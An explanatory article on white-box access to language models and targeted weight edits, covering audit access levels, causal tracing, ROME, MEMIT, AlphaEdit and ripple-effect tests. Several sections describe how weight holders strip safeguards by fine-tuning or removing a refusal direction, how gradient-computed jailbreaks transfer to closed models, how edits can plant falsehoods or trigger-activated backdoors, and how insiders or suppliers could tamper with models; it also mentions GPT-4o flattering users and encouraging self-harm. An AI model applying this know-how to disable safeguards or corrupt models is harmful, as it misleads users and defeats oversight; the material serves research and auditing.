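# White-box access and targeted weight edits in language models

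## What can someone do with a model's weights that an ordinary user cannot?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. People who use a chatbot don't see or change these numbers; they send text to a company's servers and read the reply. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, inspect its intermediate results and change the weights themselves. Researchers have learned to make such changes with some precision. Without further training, a computed adjustment to a small part of a model can change its answer to one factual question or stop it refusing requests. The same methods can plant a falsehood, or a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal.

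A checkpoint is the file, or set of files, that holds a model's weights. Some developers release it and others do not. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemma 4 among the open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks levels of access from least to most open: models nobody outside the company can use, chat applications and programming interfaces, interfaces that let customers train the model further, and downloadable weights. Open weights do not make a model open source, since most publishers keep the training data and training code private.

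### What the weights compute

A model's weights stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations, the numbers it computes from the weights while processing an input, differ between a question about chess and one about tax law. Someone who edits a weight changes every later computation that uses it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the account of this process that most later work on editing relies on. It calls the running vector for each token the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds a result to it, but the stream does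 no processing of its own. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). With h for the stream and ℓ for the number of the block, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps as

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

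h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Because each step is an addition, the stream at the end equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added along the way. A last matrix turns that total into scores for the next token. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all the later ones, unless one of them cancels it, and so a change to a single layer can reach the output.

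Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the head copies across. In "The capital of France is", attention lets the position of the last word receive information about France. Attention heads read from the current token and all those before it, whereas an MLP layer works only on the current position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

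The MLP layer matters most for what follows. *Tracr* (2023), a paper on transformers that a compiler builds for interpretability research, gives the standard formula:

MLP(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂

Here x is the stream at one token, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying this out gives a sum with one term per neuron:

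MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where aᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

The vector kᵢ is the i-th column of W₁ and determines which streams the neuron responds to. The neuron's activation, aᵢ, is the strength of that response. The vector vᵢ is the i-th row of W₂ and determines what the neuron adds to the stream. If the activation is 3, the neuron adds three times vᵢ. Both kᵢ and vᵢ are weights. Replacing vᵢ changes what the neuron adds to a given stream but not how strongly it responds.

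Barez and colleagues describe how individual neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so editing one neuron can disturb behaviour the editor never looked at. MLP layers are also large, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. With a stream of 4,096 dimensions, that makes 16,384 neurons and about 134 million weights in one layer's two matrices. People still edit MLP layers because these layers are often involved in recalling facts.

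### From queries to write access

How much an outsider can learn about a model, or do to it, depends on their access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compared kinds of access for auditors, the outside evaluators who check a system for risks. They observed that audits of the leading systems had mostly relied on black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Their comparison applies equally to attackers, who use many of the same techniques.

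With queries alone, an auditor can run test sets, and an attacker can write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. Both can automate the search and try thousands of variants. This can reveal failures, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so finding no failures does not prove, without further assumptions, that the model has none. Casper and colleagues add that ordinary test sets tend to miss failures tied to unusual inputs, including backdoors (planted behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present). A tester who sees only replies also cannot examine the model separately from any filter that screens its inputs or outputs.

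Mathbabe's blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by someone whose company does black-box audits, disputes Casper and colleagues' list of limitations and puts their paper down to academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more measured case for black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. It argues that queries are easy to repeat, do not depend on how the system works inside, record how it would behave in practice, and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. Much of this is compatible with what Casper and colleagues claim. A query provides good evidence about the input it contains, which may be enough for a tool whose everyday inputs an auditor can sample, but not for detecting a behaviour that someone has deliberately tied to an input nobody would think of trying.

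Some providers also reveal partial outputs, most often the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. This is one of many forms of grey-box access. Suppose a rewording lowers the chance of a refusal from 99 to 90 per cent. Someone who reads a single reply to each version will probably see two refusals, but someone with the probabilities can tell that the rewording helped. An attacker can use that information to decide what to try next, and an auditor can use it to notice a safeguard weakening before it fails.

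With white-box access, an outsider can read the model's weights and activations. An auditor can then train a probe, a small classifier that recovers specific information from the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Black-box testers could only collect conversations and look for signs of it. If a probe could not predict from the activations whether a user had professed conservative or liberal views, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. An attacker can use the same tools to find which internal signals accompany a refusal. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also alter the activations while the model runs, which exposes some failures that are hard to trigger through text. However, someone who can read the weights may still not understand them. Zingg and colleagues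 point out that weights, unlike program code, have no clear semantic link to behaviour.

Anyone who can run a copy of the model can also compute gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each number in a calculation would raise or lower a chosen score, such as the probability of a harmful reply. This lets an attacker direct a search instead of trying changes blindly. Attackers on image systems can use the gradient to adjust each pixel. Text is harder because tokens are discrete, so some attacks on language models use the gradient to choose promising substitutions and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and human testers and black-box searches would be unlikely to find them. They can also work on other models. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models from 2023, came from prompts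 that researchers had computed on an open model. Auditors can use gradient-based attacks to test a model more rigorously, and passing such a test justifies more confidence in the model than passing one based on guesswork.

All of this leaves the model as it was. Write access, the ability to change the weights of a copy, does not. Casper and colleagues include it in white-box access, which for them covers fine-tuning along with weights, activations and gradients, but it raises separate questions about who can come to harm. There are three main ways to use it:

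- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, so that the gradient shifts many weights a little at a time.
- A computed edit skips the training and solves directly for a change to chosen weights, such as a rank-one update that rewrites a fact or the removal of a direction that carries refusal.
- A change to a single neuron silences it, amplifies it or overwrites its output vector.

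Fine-tuning is the best-documented of these methods for an attacker. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures built into a language model. Auditors can also use fine-tuning to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Some companies sell a restricted version, in which the customer supplies examples and the company trains a copy of the model that stays on its servers. None of these methods is guaranteed to work as intended. Barez and colleagues stress that even correctly identifying a mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can also contribute to it.

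Auditors can benefit from all of this without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, under which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. They also suggest hosting auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host international inspectors. A safe interface is difficult to build because some outputs that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, might let a recipient reconstruct the weights. But in their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters. Auditors can work without that ability, but it matters most to an attacker who wants to use a model without supervision or pass on an altered version of it.

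### Whose copy changes

Editing a downloaded model changes only that copy, not the developer's checkpoint or any other download. To mislead other people through the model's answers, the editor has to get them to run the altered copy or use a service that runs it.

Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards for their own use, and the people this puts at risk may never use the model themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that a holder can trivially switch off external input and output filters. The developer cannot take the model back. When OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the earlier version, but it could not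 do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Releasing a safer version later would not help much, because a person who wants the unsafe behaviour has no reason to install it.

Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, but this does not give the model knowledge it lacks. Even fine-tuning can fail to produce a dangerous ability. OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Bengio and colleagues mention this result alongside other research in which retraining on harmful examples did disable safeguards.

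The other threat is a supplier who corrupts a model for someone else to use. The victim is the user, who believes the model is sound. This attack is more demanding because the altered model has to reach the user, pass whatever checks the user makes, and behave normally in most respects. Zingg and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who can edit a popular open-weight model and republish it as the original, from a developer, who can release a model built to act against its own users. Open-weight models are especially exposed because many people often modify and redistribute them in turn, and any one of those people can introduce a harmful behaviour.

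A closed model can also be tampered with by people inside the company who have access to its weights, training data or training code. A malicious insider doesn't have to persuade anyone to download the altered model. Any change that gets past the company's controls reaches all its customers, who can test the model only by querying it. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who slips in training data that makes a model more likely to write insecure code. The obstacles to such an attack are the company's own code reviews, data audits, access restrictions and evaluations before release.

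Someone who steals a company's closed weights can read and alter the copy at will. The thief can therefore strip the safeguards from a model more capable than most publicly available ones, and has no reputation or business to protect. The company's customers still use the unaltered original. To corrupt their answers, an intruder would have to change the weights on the company's own systems, which requires the kind of access an insider has. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, such as by getting into Microsoft's email systems. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and estimate that some remedies, such as securing hardware supply chains, would take years.

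## How can a single fact be found in the weights and rewritten?

To change one of a language model's answers without changing the others, someone with write access needs to know which weights to alter and by how much. Researchers worked out a method for simple facts between 2020 and 2022, and many later editing methods build on it. The researchers represented a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". An edit makes the model give a new object for the same subject and relation. The method is based on the idea that the MLP layers work as a kind of memory.

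### MLP layers as a memory

Each neuron in an MLP layer reads the stream through its input weights, kᵢ, and adds to it through its output weights, vᵢ. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, and treated each pair as one memory. These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike the ones that attention heads compute anew for every token. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the inventors of the transformer with making this comparison in 2017. Geva and colleagues went further and examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

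Researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and picked ten neurons at random from each layer. For each of the 160 neurons, they found the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered between 65 and 80 per cent of the openings. In the lower layers, the pattern was often just a shared last word. For example, one neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, neurons responded more often to topics, such as television shows or ranges of time.

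The evidence about the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into scores for the next token and compared the top-scoring token with the word that followed in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In the upper layers the two matched for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons, far more than the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but in the lower ten layers they almost never matched. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, so changing one value vector changes only one of hundreds of contributions to the layer's output. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

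Interpretability researchers still use this picture. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what the layer does.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They gave prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" to BERT, a model that fills in blanks. The version they used has 12 blocks of 3,072 neurons each, about 37,000 total.

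To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its normal value, a, and at each step measured the gradient of the correct answer's probability, P. The score is

score = a × (average of ∂P/∂a along the way)

A high score means the neuron's activity raises the probability of the right answer. Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the grammar of a prompt rather than the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues worded each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of the wordings.

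This left Dai and colleagues with about four neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. When they set the chosen neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29 per cent on average, and when they doubled the activations, it rose by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons picked only for being highly active had almost no effect. The chosen neurons therefore influence the answer, but most of its probability remains without them, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

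They then tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the value vector of each chosen neuron and adding a larger multiple of the new answer's vector. The new answer came top in 34.4 per cent of cases, and in another 14 per cent something else replaced the old answer. The same operation on random neurons never succeeded. Erasing a whole relation worked somewhat better. When they zeroed the value vectors of 20 neurons linked to places of birth, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) doubled on that relation and rose by 1 per cent on the others.

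### Networks trained to make edits

Other researchers used a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, to output changes to the model's weights. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) introduced one called KnowledgeEditor in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They trained it to alter one fact while disturbing the rest of the model's knowledge as little as possible, and tested it on a BERT model for fact-checking and a BART model for question answering.

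KnowledgeEditor takes in the question, the wrong answer and the desired answer. For each weight matrix W that it edits, it then adjusts an ordinary training step:

W′ = W − α(m ⊙ ∇W) + b

Here ∇W is the gradient, m is a mask that strengthens or weakens each gradient entry, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, α sets the overall size and b is an extra shift. De Cao and colleagues found that these updates tended to concentrate in a small part of the model, which suggested that a fact might depend on few components.

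In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) developed another hypernetwork, MEND. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of the matrix's input vector and the error vector at its output. MEND makes the task more manageable by transforming these two vectors, which are far smaller than the matrix. KnowledgeEditor has to keep its mask and shift very simple because the full matrices are so large, and Mitchell and colleagues suspected that this simplicity explained its poor results on one of their tests.

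A trained hypernetwork makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, but training it takes hours or days. It also does not reveal how the model retrieves the fact.

### Tracing where a fact is recalled

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, then edited the fact with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

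In causal tracing, researchers run the same prompt through a model three times. The prompt might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". On the clean run, they record every activation. On the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model loses much of the information about it. On the third run, they add the noise again but restore the clean run's vector at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the model needed to recall the fact.

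Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the average probability of the right answer fell from 27 per cent on the clean run to 8.5 per cent on the corrupted run, a loss of 18.6 points. Restoring vectors near the end of the prompt in the last layers recovered much of this loss, as expected, because the model computes its answer there. The new finding was that restoring vectors much earlier, at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, also helped. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average.

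Meng and colleagues then tested the MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring MLP outputs at the end of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. The benefit vanished when they restored vectors in the lowest layers but held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, so it seems the middle MLP layers must process the subject's vector before the model can use the fact.

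From this they proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. Some facts departed from the average pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last token of the name. The MLP result came from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP layer generally did almost nothing, so it points to a band of layers rather than a single storage site.

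They chose layer 18, at the centre of this band, and conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold the fact. They then tried edits at different layers and tokens. Edits at the last token of the subject's name worked best, and these carried over to new wordings most often at layer 18. This supports their choice, though later researchers disputed how much causal tracing helps in deciding where to edit.

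### The rank-one update

ROME changes only the second matrix of the chosen MLP layer, here called W. It uses "key" and "value" in a broader sense than Geva and colleagues do. A key, k, is the list of activations of all the neurons in the layer, and a value, v, is the layer's whole output. W maps the key to the value, so Wk = v. To edit a fact, ROME finds the key that stands for the subject and a value that would produce the new answer, then changes W so that it maps this key to this value.

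To find the subject's key, k∗, Meng and colleagues run the model on short texts that end with the subject, such as a few random words followed by "Space Needle", and record the neurons' activations at the subject's last token. They average these activations over several texts so that the key does not depend on one context.

A gradient search looks for the target value v∗, an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer when substituted for the layer's normal output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit places it in another city. No weights change at this stage, because the search adjusts only this vector.

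The last step is to change W so that k∗ produces v∗ while other keys produce nearly what they did before. Let K be a matrix whose columns are ordinary keys, collected from ordinary text, and let C = KKᵀ. This is the second-moment matrix, which records how strongly ordinary keys point in each direction. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to the existing keys and values. The problem is then to find the W′ that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least, in total squared distance, while meeting the condition W′k∗ = v∗. The standard method for a minimum under a condition gives

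(W′ − W)C = Lk∗ᵀ

where L is a column vector still to be found. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

Putting this into W′k∗ = v∗ then fixes L:

L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The change to W is one column vector times one row vector, which makes it a rank-one update. It can alter every number in the matrix, but only in this restricted pattern. For any other key k, the output moves by

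(v∗ − Wk∗) × ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The edit therefore moves every key's output along the same line, and only the distance differs. The fraction is 1 for k∗ and 0 for a key whose output doesn't change.

Nobody can list all the keys a model will ever compute, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles. They only needed C up to a constant factor, because multiplying it by any nonzero number leaves the update unchanged.

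### A worked example in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1), so the edit has to turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). The difference v∗ − Wk∗ is (−1, 1).

Suppose first that C is also the identity, so that no direction is more common than another. Then C⁻¹k∗ = (1, 0) and L = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

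W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as required. But it also turns the key (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps with k∗, into (0, 1.4). The key (0, 1), which does not overlap with k∗, is unchanged.

Now let C = [[6.76, 4.32], [4.32, 4.24]]. This describes a body of text in which keys point mostly along (0.8, 0.6), with ten times the weight of the direction at right angles to it. Now C⁻¹k∗ = (0.424, −0.432), and its product with k∗ is 0.424. Dividing (−1, 1) by 0.424 gives L ≈ (−2.36, 2.36), and so

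W′ ≈ [[0, 1.02], [1, −0.02]]

| Key | Output before the edit | After, with C the identity | After, with the second C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), common | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.61, 0.79) |
| (0, 1), rarer | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −0.02) |

Both versions make the edit exactly. With the second C, the output for the common key changes only slightly, but the output for the rarer key (0, 1), which the simpler version left alone, turns almost at right angles to its old direction. The total squared disturbance over the text described by the second C falls from 13.5 to 4.7, as intended, but the method achieves this by moving the damage onto rare inputs. A test on ordinary text may therefore show little harm even when the edit has badly changed the response to an unusual input. How rare an input is depends on the text used to estimate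 C, so the method would give little protection to a kind of input missing from Wikipedia.

### How well single edits work

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert into the model. They used falsehoods because the unedited model gives them low probability, so a successful edit is unlikely to reflect what the model already tended to produce. The formula works the same way for true corrections and falsehoods, so it could also be used maliciously.

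They evaluated the edits with three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more likely than the true one on the original prompt. The paraphrase score is the same measure for rewordings of that prompt. The neighbourhood score is how often the true answer remains more likely than the inserted one for similar subjects, such as other buildings in the same city. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, edited one fact at a time.

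| Editor | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Most of the editors could make the model produce the new answer to the exact prompt, but they differed in how the edit affected rewordings and unrelated subjects. Plain fine-tuning carried over to rewordings but also spread to unrelated subjects. Limited fine-tuning spread less but often failed when the wording changed. The knowledge-neuron method, which its inventors had tested on BERT, barely worked here. ROME was the only editor to score well on all three measures, and it did about as well on GPT-J, a model with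 6 billion parameters.

On zsRE, an older question-answering test, ROME inserted 99.8 per cent of the facts, but versions of KnowledgeEditor and MEND trained specially for that test handled rewordings better. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

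Some generated texts suggest that an edit can do more than swap one word for another. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model described it as standing across from St Peter's Basilica. But each edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Each edit took about two seconds on one graphics processor and didn't require training a hypernetwork.

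### From one fact to thousands

ROME inserts one fact at a time. When applied repeatedly to GPT-J, it performed well for about the first ten edits but was getting worse by 32 edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads the weight changes across several layers.

Within a layer, MEMIT drops ROME's demand that each new key give exactly its new value. It looks instead for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new facts combined. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys, and let R hold the matching errors, meaning the desired outputs minus the current ones. The change to the matrix is

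Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ serves the same purpose as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of a single objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME memorises the new association exactly, while MEMIT allows some error, so it can solve for a whole batch of edits at once.

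In the two-dimensional example, with the second C as C₀ and a single new fact, MEMIT's formula moves the output for k∗ only 30 per cent of the way, from (1, 0) to about (0.70, 0.30). Unlike in ROME, the scale of the matrix matters. Dividing C₀ by ten would give the old facts less weight and move the output about 81 per cent of the way.

To spread the change over layers, MEMIT first finds, for each fact, what the residual stream should contain at the top of a chosen band of layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing picked out layers 3 to 8. MEMIT works upwards, editing layer 3 to supply a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 has to supply the rest. It runs the model again after each edit because changing a lower layer alters the keys in higher ones. Meng and colleagues spread the change because earlier work had found that smaller weight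 changes made edits more robust.

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT with 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J. It reached 98.9 per cent efficacy and 88.6 per cent on paraphrases, while the neighbourhood score fell from 83.5 to 73.7. Repeated ROME edits scored about 50 on all three measures. MEND barely changed the model. Fine-tuning scored well on efficacy but made the model's text badly repetitive. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, MEMIT scored 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 on the same measures. The 10,000 edits to GPT-J took about seven and a half hours, though the researchers noted that much of the calculation could run in parallel.

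These results come from inserting all the facts at once. Updating a model week by week is harder, because each new edit goes into a model that already contains earlier ones. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers used MEMIT to add 2,000 facts to GPT-J one by one. The model lost just over a third as many of the earlier edits as it did with ROME, but its neighbourhood score still declined steadily.

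### Keeping edits away from other facts

ROME and MEMIT both try to keep the disturbance to old facts small. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule it out for a chosen set of facts. They collected the keys for 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia and put them in a matrix, K₀. They then looked for directions that none of these keys use, known as the null space. A projection matrix, P, removes from any proposed change Δ the part that would affect the protected keys, so that ΔPK₀ = 0. The protected keys then give the same outputs as before:

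(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The full update looks much like MEMIT's:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of facts that earlier edits inserted, and including them discourages a new edit from overwriting an old one. The identity matrix, I, keeps the change from growing too large. P does not depend on the new facts, so an editor can compute it once and reuse it.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose (0.8, 0.6) is the only protected key and the edit must still turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) exactly. The change can then use only the direction at right angles to the protected key, which gives

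W′ ≈ [[0, 1.33], [1, −0.33]]

The output for the key (0.8, 0.6) doesn't change. The output for (0, 1) moves to about (1.33, −0.33), further than under ROME, so fully protecting one key does more damage to the unprotected one. Real models have thousands of directions and may have more room to avoid such conflicts, but the null space is still finite.

The guarantee is also only approximate in practice. Ordinary keys have at least a small component in almost every direction. Fang and colleagues treat directions where these components are very small as empty, so an edit can still shift the protected outputs slightly.

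They compared the methods on 2,000 CounterFact edits made in sequence. For AlphaEdit this meant 20 batches of 100.

| Model and editor | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
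| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

On Llama 3, AlphaEdit did far better on every measure. On GPT-J, MEMIT already inserted nearly all the facts, so AlphaEdit's gain was mostly in leaving facts about neighbouring subjects unchanged. AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score on Llama 3 was still more than 20 points below that of the unedited model. Its guarantee covers the sampled keys, which may not include the key for a neighbouring subject.

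Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated these experiments with the original code. They confirmed the three main scores, getting 99.3, 93.4 and 69.0 on Llama 3, but could not reproduce those for the quality of longer generated text. On Llama 3, they measured 3.4 for the consistency of such text with the new fact, while Fang and colleagues had reported 32.4. Their score for the unedited model was also far below the published one, so the difference may come from the measurement rather than the edits, but they left this question open.

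They also applied AlphaEdit to newer models, including Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, and found that its advantage did not carry over equally to all of them. They attribute this to differences in design. For example, the editing code expects separate weight matrices with particular roles, but Phi-3 merges some of them. They also tested up to 10,000 edits in steps of 1,000, and performance held steady up to about 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Changing a handful of facts would never reach that limit, but using edits to keep a model up to date might.

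The AlphaEdit results from 2024 and 2026 compare AlphaEdit with earlier methods, so they do not establish which editor is now the strongest. They also come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model in the MEMIT tests had 20 billion.

Some newer editing methods don't change the weights. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) describes a small network that replaces the model's internal representation of a subject while the model runs. For Llama 2 7B, a simple version takes up 64 megabytes, however many facts it changes. The altered answers depend on this network, so anyone who shares the edited model has to include it.

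## What else changes when a fact is edited?

A surgical edit would change one fact and whatever follows from it, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores measure only part of this. From 2023, researchers tested edited models more broadly, and the edits did much worse.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, averaged over many facts, to help choose which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then used ROME to insert a false answer for each at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If a fact is easiest to change where the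 model stores it, edits should score higher at the layers where tracing found a strong effect.

Causal tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet both methods work well.

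ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This may partly explain the result, but the result also held for paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, for GPT-2 XL and for other editors. Hase and colleagues then varied the task, for example by erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, a task that closely copies the tracing procedure. Even then, it explained only 3 per cent more of the variation in edit success.

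If edits in many other places work just as well, a successful edit is only weak evidence that the fact is stored where the edit was made. Dai and colleagues, among others, had used such edits to support their claims about where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there and observing that the answer changed.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing is still informative because it shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, even though it doesn't show where an edit would work best. It also drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work best. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several others have added to the residual stream, but they do not test this. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. The result means that someone who only wants to change an answer doesn't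 need to know where the model stores the original fact.

### Consequences that do not follow

Facts depend on one another, so changing one should change others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects and built a set of 4,000 edits to test them. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. If the model has taken this in, it should also accept that:

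- Carminowe's siblings include Prince, because being a sibling works both ways.
- The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's profession.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe, because Prince founded the label.
- The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe, because that is Prince's full name.

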